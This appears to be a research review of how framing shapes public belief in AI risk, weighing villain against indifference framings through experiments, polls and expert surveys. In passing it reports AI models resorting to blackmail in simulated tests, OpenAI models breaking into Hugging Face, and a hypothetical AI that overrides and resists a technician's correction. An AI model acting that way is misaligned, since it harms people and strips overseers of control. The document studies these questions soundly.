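One text said that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another said that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Some people read both texts and some read neither. One group saw images of an Amazon smart speaker with the logo of Apple's Siri, another saw two real household robots, and a third saw a Terminator with the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 Avengers film. A fourth group saw no images. Everyone then said how much they supported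 developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

The images alone had no significant effect on support, and the texts had a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no extra text.

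However, the effect of an image depended on the text beside it. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful text came with the speaker and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, when the alarming text came with Skynet and Ultron. That gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest averages. The two groups also differed in both text and image, so comparing them does not show how much Skynet added.

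Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people did not know what to conclude from the images alone, and that a text with a similar message helped to interpret them. If so, a picture of the Terminator would do very little above a neutral article about chatbots, but could make an article about extinction slightly more alarming. In *A Clearer Picture*, however, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues found that images from war and conflict news, shown alone, affected opinions more than text did. War photographs record real events, unlike pictures of Ultron, which may explain the difference.

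In this report's terms, the alarming sentence is a general doom message, because it gives no mechanism, and the film images are villain framing. No group saw anything like the indifference framing. The control group wasn't entirely neutral, because the definition everyone read included the phrase "computers being able to think for themselves". The score measures support for AI rather than fear of it. Someone who became more convinced that AI could end humanity might support more public funding for research in the hope of preventing that, and their answer would count as approval of AI.

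### People who watch a lot of science fiction

Brewer and colleagues did not find that people who watch more science fiction are more opposed to AI on average, as we would expect if films made people afraid of it. In March 2020, people who watched science fiction nearly every day were about as supportive of AI as people who rarely or never did, once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, education and politics. The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later, and science-fiction viewing did not predict whether they had become more or less supportive.

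Science-fiction viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the keenest science-fiction viewers ended up more supportive than non-viewers, at 2.89 against 2.30 on the same scale from 0 to 4. Among the keenest viewers, those who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up much less supportive than those who never did, at 1.77 against 2.65. Brewer and colleagues had predicted the first pattern, because technology news in 2020 was mostly favourable and might make Hollywood's threats look exaggerated. They suggest the second arose because people find menacing machines more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. All the combinations together explained less than one percent of the differences in people's later opinions, so neither pattern should carry much weight.

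Even if heavy viewers had been far more afraid, that wouldn't show that the films had frightened them. People who already distrust machines may choose films in which the machines lose. Some other trait, such as an interest in catastrophes, could lead a person both to watch *The Terminator* and to worry about AI. Worried people may also be better at remembering which robot films they have seen, which would affect Young and Carpenter's results in particular. The lack of an overall link is open to similar doubts, because enthusiasm for technology could draw people to science fiction and hide a frightening effect of the films.

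Brewer and colleagues interviewed the same people twice and controlled for each person's opinion in March, so viewers' earlier hostility to AI can't by itself explain the link between viewing and later changes in opinion. This helps a little, but something else about the viewers could still have changed their minds over the summer.

Their question about viewing was also very broad. It asked how often people watched science fiction, so a fan of *Star Trek*, with its kindly android Data, would count the same as a fan of *The Terminator*. *Great Expectations?*, a study of what people expect from social robots, measured viewing more precisely by asking which of 16 robot films and series people had seen, how well they remembered them and how negative or positive they found the main robots. This method would separate hostile robots from friendly ones, though it would not solve the problem that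 people choose their own films.

### Human-like wording

Anthropomorphic language gives a machine human traits, such as thinking, wanting or deciding. Critics say it misleads people about what AI can do and distorts policy. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether it changes what readers believe.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They excluded people with a background in computer science and dropped anyone who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong, which left 815. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages from three published articles, then answered more questions. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems,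 such as the one that suggests films on Netflix.

The researchers prepared two versions of each set of articles, with the same facts in both. To make a text less human-like, they replaced verbs associated with people or rewrote sentences so that people were using the AI rather than the AI acting by itself. In an article on language models, for instance, they changed "how they think and make the decisions they do", which nobody fully understands, to "the mechanisms behind them".

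The questions covered 13 outcomes in five areas: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether AI will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

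Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be under two hypotheses, here that the wording has no effect and that it has some effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. For losing control of AI, the combined Bayes factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, so the results were about seven times as probable if the wording made no difference. They treated anything above 3 as moderate evidence and anything above 10 as strong.

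But the answer depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. Hou and colleagues assumed that, if the wording mattered, an effect of about half a point on a five-point scale would not be unusual. That is large for this field. In the experiment with Skynet and Ultron, the difference between promising a better world and warning of the end of humanity was 0.18 points. Data that count against a half-point effect may be little evidence for or against an effect of a tenth of a point.

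Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology with half the expected effect. Under the original assumption, 7 of the 13 outcomes for language models and 10 of the 13 for recommendation systems counted as evidence of no effect. With the smaller expected effect, only 2 outcomes for language models and 3 for recommendation systems did, and the rest were inconclusive. No outcome passed the threshold for a real effect under either assumption. The study is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but a small one remains possible, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention two earlier experiments in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording did not change people's overall judgements of AI products.

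The villain and indifference framings differ in whether they present the machine as a culprit. In the results on responsibility, human-like wording did not shift blame from developers to the machine, which suggests that it did not encourage people to see the machine that way. But the harms in these questions were mostly familiar errors, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong advice about allergies. Readers might divide the blame differently after a story in which an AI fights off the person trying to stop it.

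Wording may also change people's idea of what AI is without changing their opinions about it. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American organization that studies public communication, reports a test of several definitions of AI. Afterwards, 21 percent of participants said they understood AI differently. The two definitions that worked best made people more aware that AI finds patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious. The picture of AI as a villain depends partly on the idea of a conscious machine, so a good definition might weaken that picture even among people whose support for AI stays the same.

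### Human-like is not the same as hostile

Hou and colleagues deliberately used explanatory articles that took no side for or against AI. None of the human-like versions presented a machine as hostile, so the experiment did not test villain framing. Most human-like language about AI is friendly or neutral, as when a company promotes its chatbot by saying that it "understands" customers.

Human-like wording also appears in both framings. In their scheme, a sentence counts as anthropomorphic if the AI acts by itself, even when the verb is ordinary. Both newspaper sentences about the cold store would qualify. In the villain version the AI "turned on its staff", and in the indifference version it kept the fans off and blocked a technician's override. Without the human-like language, the indifference version would describe a ventilation program that people had set up badly, and would omit that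 the system resisted correction.

So an advocate who prefers the indifference framing has to change the motive the machine is given, not just avoid words like "wants" and "decides". None of the experiments described so far compared a machine that hates people with one whose goal doesn't include them, while keeping everything else the same.

### The Doomsday texts and losing control

Hou and colleagues checked whether a single reading session could change opinions at all by giving another 100 people, 97 of whom passed the reading test, three articles about the dangers of AI. They called this the Doomsday condition. The articles were an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* report on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an article by Anthropic about simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

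These readers came to see AI as worse for society, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Everyone answered this question in the same words before and after reading, so the answers are directly comparable. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to misalignment, which was whether people could lose control of AI.

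The reason lies partly in the questions. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading. The earlier ones were easy to agree with, such as whether AI systems can influence people's opinions. The later ones were more extreme, such as whether people might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, including the people who had just read about catastrophe. The average changes make more sense side by side:

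| What people read | Agreement that people could lose control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plainer wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
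| Doomsday articles | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The Doomsday readers' agreement fell least. All five groups started at nearly the same level and answered the harder questions afterwards, so the differences between groups are more informative than the size of each fall. The gap between the Doomsday readers and those who read about recommendation systems is more than half a point, which is almost certainly too large to be chance. The gaps between the Doomsday readers and the two groups that read about language models are 0.15 and 0.27 points, and the smaller could easily be chance.

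This suggests that the Doomsday articles made loss of control seem more believable, at least compared with articles about software for choosing films and shoes. Alternatively, those comparison articles may have reassured their readers. The reading test also excluded 19 percent of those who read the plainer articles on language models, but only 3 percent of the Doomsday readers. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, so they did not establish an effect on beliefs about control, though their averages suggest there may be one.

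The safety-testing questions also changed between the two surveys, but here comparing the groups strengthens the finding, because readers of the neutral articles became slightly more confident in testing while the Doomsday readers became less confident.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That seems right, but the experiment can't show which part of the substance changed people's minds, because the Doomsday articles covered several kinds of threat. They described an AI whose goals drift away from the original ones, machines seeking power, floods of false information and a chatbot that threatens to reveal an executive's affair. Some of this is close to the indifference framing, some is misuse, and the blackmail looks like villainy whatever its cause.

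It also included a writing task, in which people described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot. The Doomsday readers used more human-like language after reading than before. The paper calls this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 falls in the range it elsewhere treats as inconclusive. If the effect is real, frightening information about AI may lead people to describe AI more like a person, even though human-like descriptions don't seem to make them more frightened.

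### Years of exposure

All of these experiments measured the effect of one more reminder of hostile robots on people who had already seen many. Suppose that growing up with stories about hostile robots lowers the average American's support for AI by half a point. In an experiment with pictures of Skynet, support would already be half a point lower both among people who see the pictures and among those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not detect that effect.

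People who avoid science fiction wouldn't make an unexposed comparison group either. Vicsek and Pinter point out that memes, stock photographs and conversation spread its images to people who have never seen the films. Three-quarters of the students they interviewed said they did not like science fiction. A better test might be to follow the same people for years, or to show some of them whole films and question them again months later. Hou and colleagues say that repeated exposure to human-like language might also have an effect that one session can't detect.

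Public fear has other plausible sources, so we can't assume that films have a long-term effect without evidence for one. *Robocalypse?* describes research suggesting that people have mixed feelings about robot autonomy itself. An autonomous machine can take over the chores, but it also acts without outside control. A person could find that unsettling without ever having seen such a machine in a film.

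The older results may also no longer hold. Carpenter tested the "killer robots" label in 2013. When Bingaman and colleagues used a smart speaker to represent real AI in March 2020, ChatGPT was more than two years away. By the first half of 2026, 89 percent of the people in the study by Hou and colleagues had used a chatbot. Vicsek and Pinter think that direct experience with such systems may change what people draw on when they imagine the future. That could weaken the Terminator's influence on people who use a chatbot every day, or strengthen it if the systems they use start to appear in the news for evading human control. The study by Hou and colleagues can't show how opinion changed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, because it collected its last answers in May 2026, two months earlier.

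## Whether people believe an AI could do harm without hating anyone

The experiments on films and wording do not show whether people see an indifferent machine as a danger at all. An advocate who explains that the AI won't hate anybody may remove the part that Piper says makes people laugh, but also removes the enemy, and listeners could then think the harm less serious or less likely. Psychologists have good evidence that intent affects how serious a harm seems, though mostly from stories about people. The evidence on likelihood is much weaker and comes mainly from small polls.

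### Harm seems worse when someone meant it

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, found that people think a harm does more damage if somebody intended it. In one experiment, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had invested badly on purpose to make the employees work harder for future profits. The loss was the same, but people who thought it was deliberate judged it more damaging to the employees and their families.

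The effect also appeared when the task was simple addition. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes two studies about a town with a severe water shortage. Participants watched losses appear quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops, and then estimated the total. Those who believed a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the right answer. Those who believed a man had diverted the water overestimated by about $2,200, even when the researchers offered money for accuracy. Ames and Fiske attribute the exaggeration to a wish to blame the culprit.

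Professional training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated accidental and intentional harms of equivalent severity. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, but the gap was larger among judges and attorneys. They rated accidental harms as less severe than the untrained group did, while their ratings of intentional harms did not differ from that group's.

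Ames and Fiske think policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, which feel highly intentional, when some of the money would do more good against global warming or malnutrition. If they are right, an advocate who says AI could do harm without malice makes the risk sound more like global warming than terrorism, and may make it seem less politically urgent. This effect is probably greatest for limited disasters, because human extinction is already about as bad as an outcome can be, and malice would hardly make it seem worse.

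But the executive in the story cut his employees' pay to raise profits, not because he hated them, so he is more like the indifferent optimizer than the Terminator. The experiments compare deliberate harm with mistakes and bad weather, not malice with indifference. An AI that carries out a plan knowing it will kill people is also acting deliberately. How serious the indifference framing sounds may therefore depend on whether listeners imagine an AI that chose the harm or one that malfunctioned.

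People may also judge machines differently. In experiments reported in *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo randomly assigned 5,904 people to read about either a human or a machine doing the same thing, such as accidentally digging up a grave. His statistical model predicted how wrong people thought an act was from how harmful and how intentional it seemed. Harm and intention reinforced each other in judgements of humans, while judgements of machines depended almost entirely on harm. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, he concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

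On that account, an evil motive would do little to make people judge an AI more harshly. However, one of Hidalgo's examples is a failed tsunami alarm, and few people would think such a machine had intentions. His model also starts from how harmful people think an act was, and intent distorted that judgement in the water-shortage studies.

### Whom people blame

The experiment closest to comparing the two framings is about blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, randomly assigned about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts and people lose money. In the misuse story, the user orders the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only asks for money and the AI chooses the method, much as a paperclip maximizer would. In the third, the AI steals the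 money because it decides that money would increase its influence over society. This report counts the third as a villain story because the AI wants power, although it hates nobody.

Participants rated the AI and the user separately on scales from 0 to 100:

| What the AI did | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | AI as a cause | User as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an order to hack | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 |
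| Chose hacking to meet the user's innocent goal | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 |
| Chose hacking to gain power for itself | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the method itself, but they blamed it almost equally whether it was serving the user's goal or its own wish for power. With about 55 people per story, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 13 points or more, so motive may still have a modest effect.

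Participants who read about the innocent request blamed the machine considerably more than the user who had made it, contrary to the usual expectation that the indifference framing directs blame towards people. But this version didn't include a company. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants then rated the developer about as much a cause of the losses as the AI, and they blamed the user less. An advocate who wants an indifference story to lead people to regulate companies should probably include the company in the story.

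The experiment can't show which version people found more believable, because each version stated as fact what the AI had done and why. Participants had no reason to ask whether a real system would act that way.

### Why some people rejected the extinction warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so people's objections to it offer some clues about the mechanism they imagined. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,407 American adults in early June and estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

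For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. The sample was not weighted to match the population, and 31.2 percent of respondents disagreed with the statement. Two researchers sorted the objections into themes. An answer could count under several themes, so the rows below overlap. The right-hand column gives each figure as a share of the whole sample, including those who agreed.

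| Objection | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | 11.2% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of harm, often because it lacks feelings or sentience | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |
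| AI has no body | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At most about 2.5 percent of the sample objected that machines have no feelings or that the whole idea comes from films. If the villain picture were the main reason for disbelief, these objections should have been more common. Some of the people who mentioned science fiction were explaining why others were afraid, rather than describing what they pictured themselves.

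A few answers do fit Piper's account closely. One person thought AI would have no reason to take over because machines "don't experience actual emotion". Another didn't see why AI "would want us to be extinct". These people looked for a motive, found none and concluded there was no danger. The indifference argument is a direct reply to this reasoning.

The indifference framing only partly answers people who expected humans to stay in control. Several said that an AI does what its programmers tell it. That is a good objection to the idea of a machine that rebels, but it doesn't rule out harm from a machine like the sorcerer's broom, which did exactly what the apprentice asked. Others asked why somebody couldn't just switch the computer off. An advocate of the framing would have to explain why a machine without feelings might resist that, and why it would succeed.

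The two most common specific objections, that other problems matter more and that AI is not a threat yet, have little to do with motive. People who thought other problems were more important often named climate change, or complained about the comparison with nuclear war in the statement they had been asked to judge. Many of those who said "not yet" were judging AI by the products they knew, and one pointed out that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. That was in 2023, and real incidents may have weakened the "not yet" objection since. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of before, made catastrophic risks plausible to focus groups.

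The percentages are still a poor measure of how many people hold each belief. Someone who writes one line to explain an answer leaves out most of what they think. For example, nearly a quarter of those who disagreed said that AI would not cause extinction, many without saying why, and some of them could have been imagining a robot army. The Rethink Priorities report also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones afterwards.

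Far more people express a belief when surveys ask about it directly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 57.2 percent of Americans agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. In the Rethink Priorities sample, only 2.7 percent both rejected that survey's statement and mentioned control. The two figures measure different things, and some people probably agree with survey statements without much thought. In the 2023 survey, 47.9 percent also agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Even so, belief in human control is clearly much more common than unprompted answers suggest, and the same may be true of the belief that a machine needs feelings to be dangerous.

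The researchers coded only the answers of people who disagreed with the statement. Imagining a villain like Skynet may have led some of the others to agree. The coding is therefore evidence against the claim that hostile-robot stories are the main reason people give for rejecting the danger, but it can't show the stories' overall effect on belief.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest other reasons why warnings of extinction fail to persuade. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The paper also says films have led people to associate an AI takeover with "superhero villains". In its test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. If the three psychological explanations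 are right, removing the villain would solve only part of the problem, because an indifferent machine would be just as deadly and unfamiliar as a malicious one.

### What happens when people hear an argument

A better way to find out whether people believe the indifference argument is to show it to them and see whether they change their minds. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal attempt to do this. Across four polls, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or a severe loss of power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. The largest poll had 500 participants and eleven arguments, one of them a control.

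In that poll, the real arguments raised estimates by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent left them unchanged. The average estimate across the polls was already 24 percent, although half the participants said 11 percent or less.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand. In these arguments, people might use AI to bring about a future others would find terrible, AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, or events could move too fast for people to control. Arguments about AI systems as powerful new agents came next. One of these, which AI Impacts calls "competent non-aligned agents", is close to the indifference argument. In another, AI is like a second species that dominates humans as humans dominate other animals.

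The poll did not test a villain framing, because none of its arguments about new agents involved an AI that hates people. It therefore cannot show whether people find human wrongdoing and haste more believable than a hostile machine. At most, it suggests that people were a little more receptive to arguments about misuse and loss of control through speed than to arguments about indifferent machines.

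The control argument makes even that doubtful. AI Impacts introduced it as another reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People found it the third most compelling argument, and only two arguments, both serious ones about extinction, raised estimates less.

If people can rate an irrelevant text as highly as a relevant one, the ratings may reflect politeness, inattention or how easy the text was to read. The changes in people's estimates were not much more informative. An even split of 500 people among eleven arguments would give each argument about 45 readers, of whom around nine would have raised their estimate and seven lowered it. A few careless answers could change how the arguments ranked. People who answered with a slider also changed their answers more often, perhaps just because it is hard to hit the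 same spot twice.

In its first poll, which had 40 participants, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. In later polls without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Someone who finds the indifference argument fairly convincing on its own may think differently after reading a reply.

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily increase concern either. In October 2025, *Study Report*, a survey by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, showed 403 Americans 16 possible problems with AI. About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the others also saw a fuller description. The full text on superintelligence set out the main steps of the indifference argument, using the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible. It also included a warning that one person might control such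 a system.

Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions increased concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just below people secretly using AI to do their work, though people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average. The report gives no separate result for the longer description of superintelligence, which could have had a worthwhile effect that was hidden by averaging it with problems such as plagiarism and low-quality content. People may also worry a lot about something they think is unlikely, so their level of concern doesn't show how plausible they find it.

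### An hour at Harvard

People changed their estimates more at a public talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at Harvard in March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares, the book's co-author and by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

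Eighty-nine people answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. These estimates assumed that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range in the second survey, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

The change was largest among people who knew little about the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 points. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Newcomers may have had more to learn, while the experts may have already heard the arguments or known enough to find Kestin's objections persuasive.

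The average increase was about five times as large as in the AI Impacts poll, even though the audience heard counterarguments. Unlike people reading a list of objections, this audience also heard Soares reply to them. But the two studies differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show why the increase was larger.

Most importantly, the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who completed the first survey did not complete the second. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though the polling was anonymous. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and Soares, whose talk it evaluated, was one of its two authors.

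The results therefore show that some interested people become more worried after an hour of argument. But the survey didn't ask why an AI would harm people, so the results can't show whether the audience accepted that a machine could do so without malice.

### Doubts among AI experts

Many specialists had not learned about instrumental convergence, the central idea of the indifference argument, even though they should find the argument easier to follow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21 percent knew it fairly well or well.

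Field found that experts fell into two groups, one that saw future AI as a tool its users can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Overall, 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, so quite a few experts accepted a conclusion of the indifference argument without knowing the technical term for it.

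Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the research, and that public debate often features cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Some respondents were safety researchers from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

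The survey included a small experiment that could have separated these explanations. Field randomly assigned the experts one of four passages, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. No passage had a significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, so it could have detected only a large effect. About 90 percent of the people Field invited did not take part in the survey.

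Many of the experts' doubts apply equally to both framings. A tool with no goals can neither hate people nor pursue paperclips at their expense. If somebody can always turn the system off, its motive hardly matters. An advocate who tells such an expert that the AI won't be malicious may be answering an objection the expert never had. Some experts were thinking of malicious AI, though. When Field asked about the biggest misconception in the debate, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies".

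### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read either a villain version or an indifference version of the same scenario and then asked how plausible it was. Carro and Lagnado came closest, but they measured blame and causation, and their power-seeking AI had no hatred or wish for revenge.

Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Their story about stolen money could be the starting point, with an ending such as one of these:

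> *Villain:* The AI emptied the accounts because it had come to despise the people who owned them.

> *Indifference:* The AI emptied the accounts because that was the fastest way to raise the total it had been told to raise.

The two endings are about the same length and each gives one reason, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the cold-store example. The researchers would need to ask separately how likely the event is and how bad it would be, since intent could easily raise one answer and lower the other. They would also need several scenarios, including some in which the AI threatens many lives, because a result about bank accounts might not apply to extinction.

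Researchers should also ask people to explain in their own words why the AI caused harm. AI Impacts asked its participants whether they understood the argument, but someone can say yes and still have misunderstood it. A person who reads the indifference version and answers that the machine "turned evil" still pictured a villain, and should not be counted as having considered and rejected the indifference argument.

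Detecting small differences in answers would require much larger groups than most of these studies had. In the experiment with Skynet and Ultron, answers after the hopeful and alarming texts differed by 0.18 points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about one point, researchers need roughly 480 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. An effect half as large would take about 1,900 people per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

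## From concern to support for regulation

Someone who comes to believe that an indifferent machine could kill people may still do nothing about it. Surveys about AI measure at least four different things that commentators tend to call "concern": whether people believe a danger is real, whether they worry about it, whether they rank it above other problems, and whether they support a policy or take action against it. Most people probably believe that a large asteroid could hit the Earth, but few worry about it, and fewer still would choose a candidate because of it. They might still want the government to pay for telescopes that look for asteroids, even if they don't worry about them.

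American polls from autumn 2026 show how far apart these outcomes can be. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, in which eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Yet AI was not voters' top concern in the midterm elections a few weeks later. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest in Gallup's poll. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026)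 cites an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

Respondents can ask the government to prioritize as many things as they like, so they don't have to give anything up when they call something a priority. Similarly, people who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement did not have to say what should matter less than the risk of extinction. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about risk and priority separately, but almost everyone called the risk a priority before the talk, so only the estimates of risk could rise much.

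### The distraction argument

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm by diverting people's and governments' limited attention and money to a hypothetical catastrophe and away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this argument, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords took a milder position, described in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords could not rule out a catastrophe, but they considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said these must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

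Other critics suspect that the distraction is deliberate. Gebru, for example, sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. This is a claim about why people issue the warnings, which is a separate question from whether the warnings do distract.

The argument also combines a claim about readers with a claim about institutions. A person who reads about extinction might care less about biased hiring software. A parliament that holds hearings on superintelligence might hold fewer on hiring software, even if voters care about both. Defenders of the warnings can reply that total attention isn't fixed, since a frightening story may interest people who would otherwise have ignored AI.

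### Three experiments with catastrophic headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about readers in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800. Nobody could take part twice.

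One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in how dramatic it was.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they said whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the article gives no result for that experiment.

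| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Both increases in the top row and the 0.18 increase below them were still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the risk of false positives from testing many hypotheses. People who read about catastrophe in the first experiment therefore became slightly more wary of ordinary harms too, rather than being distracted from them.

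The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small fall is therefore still possible, but one of 0.42 is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

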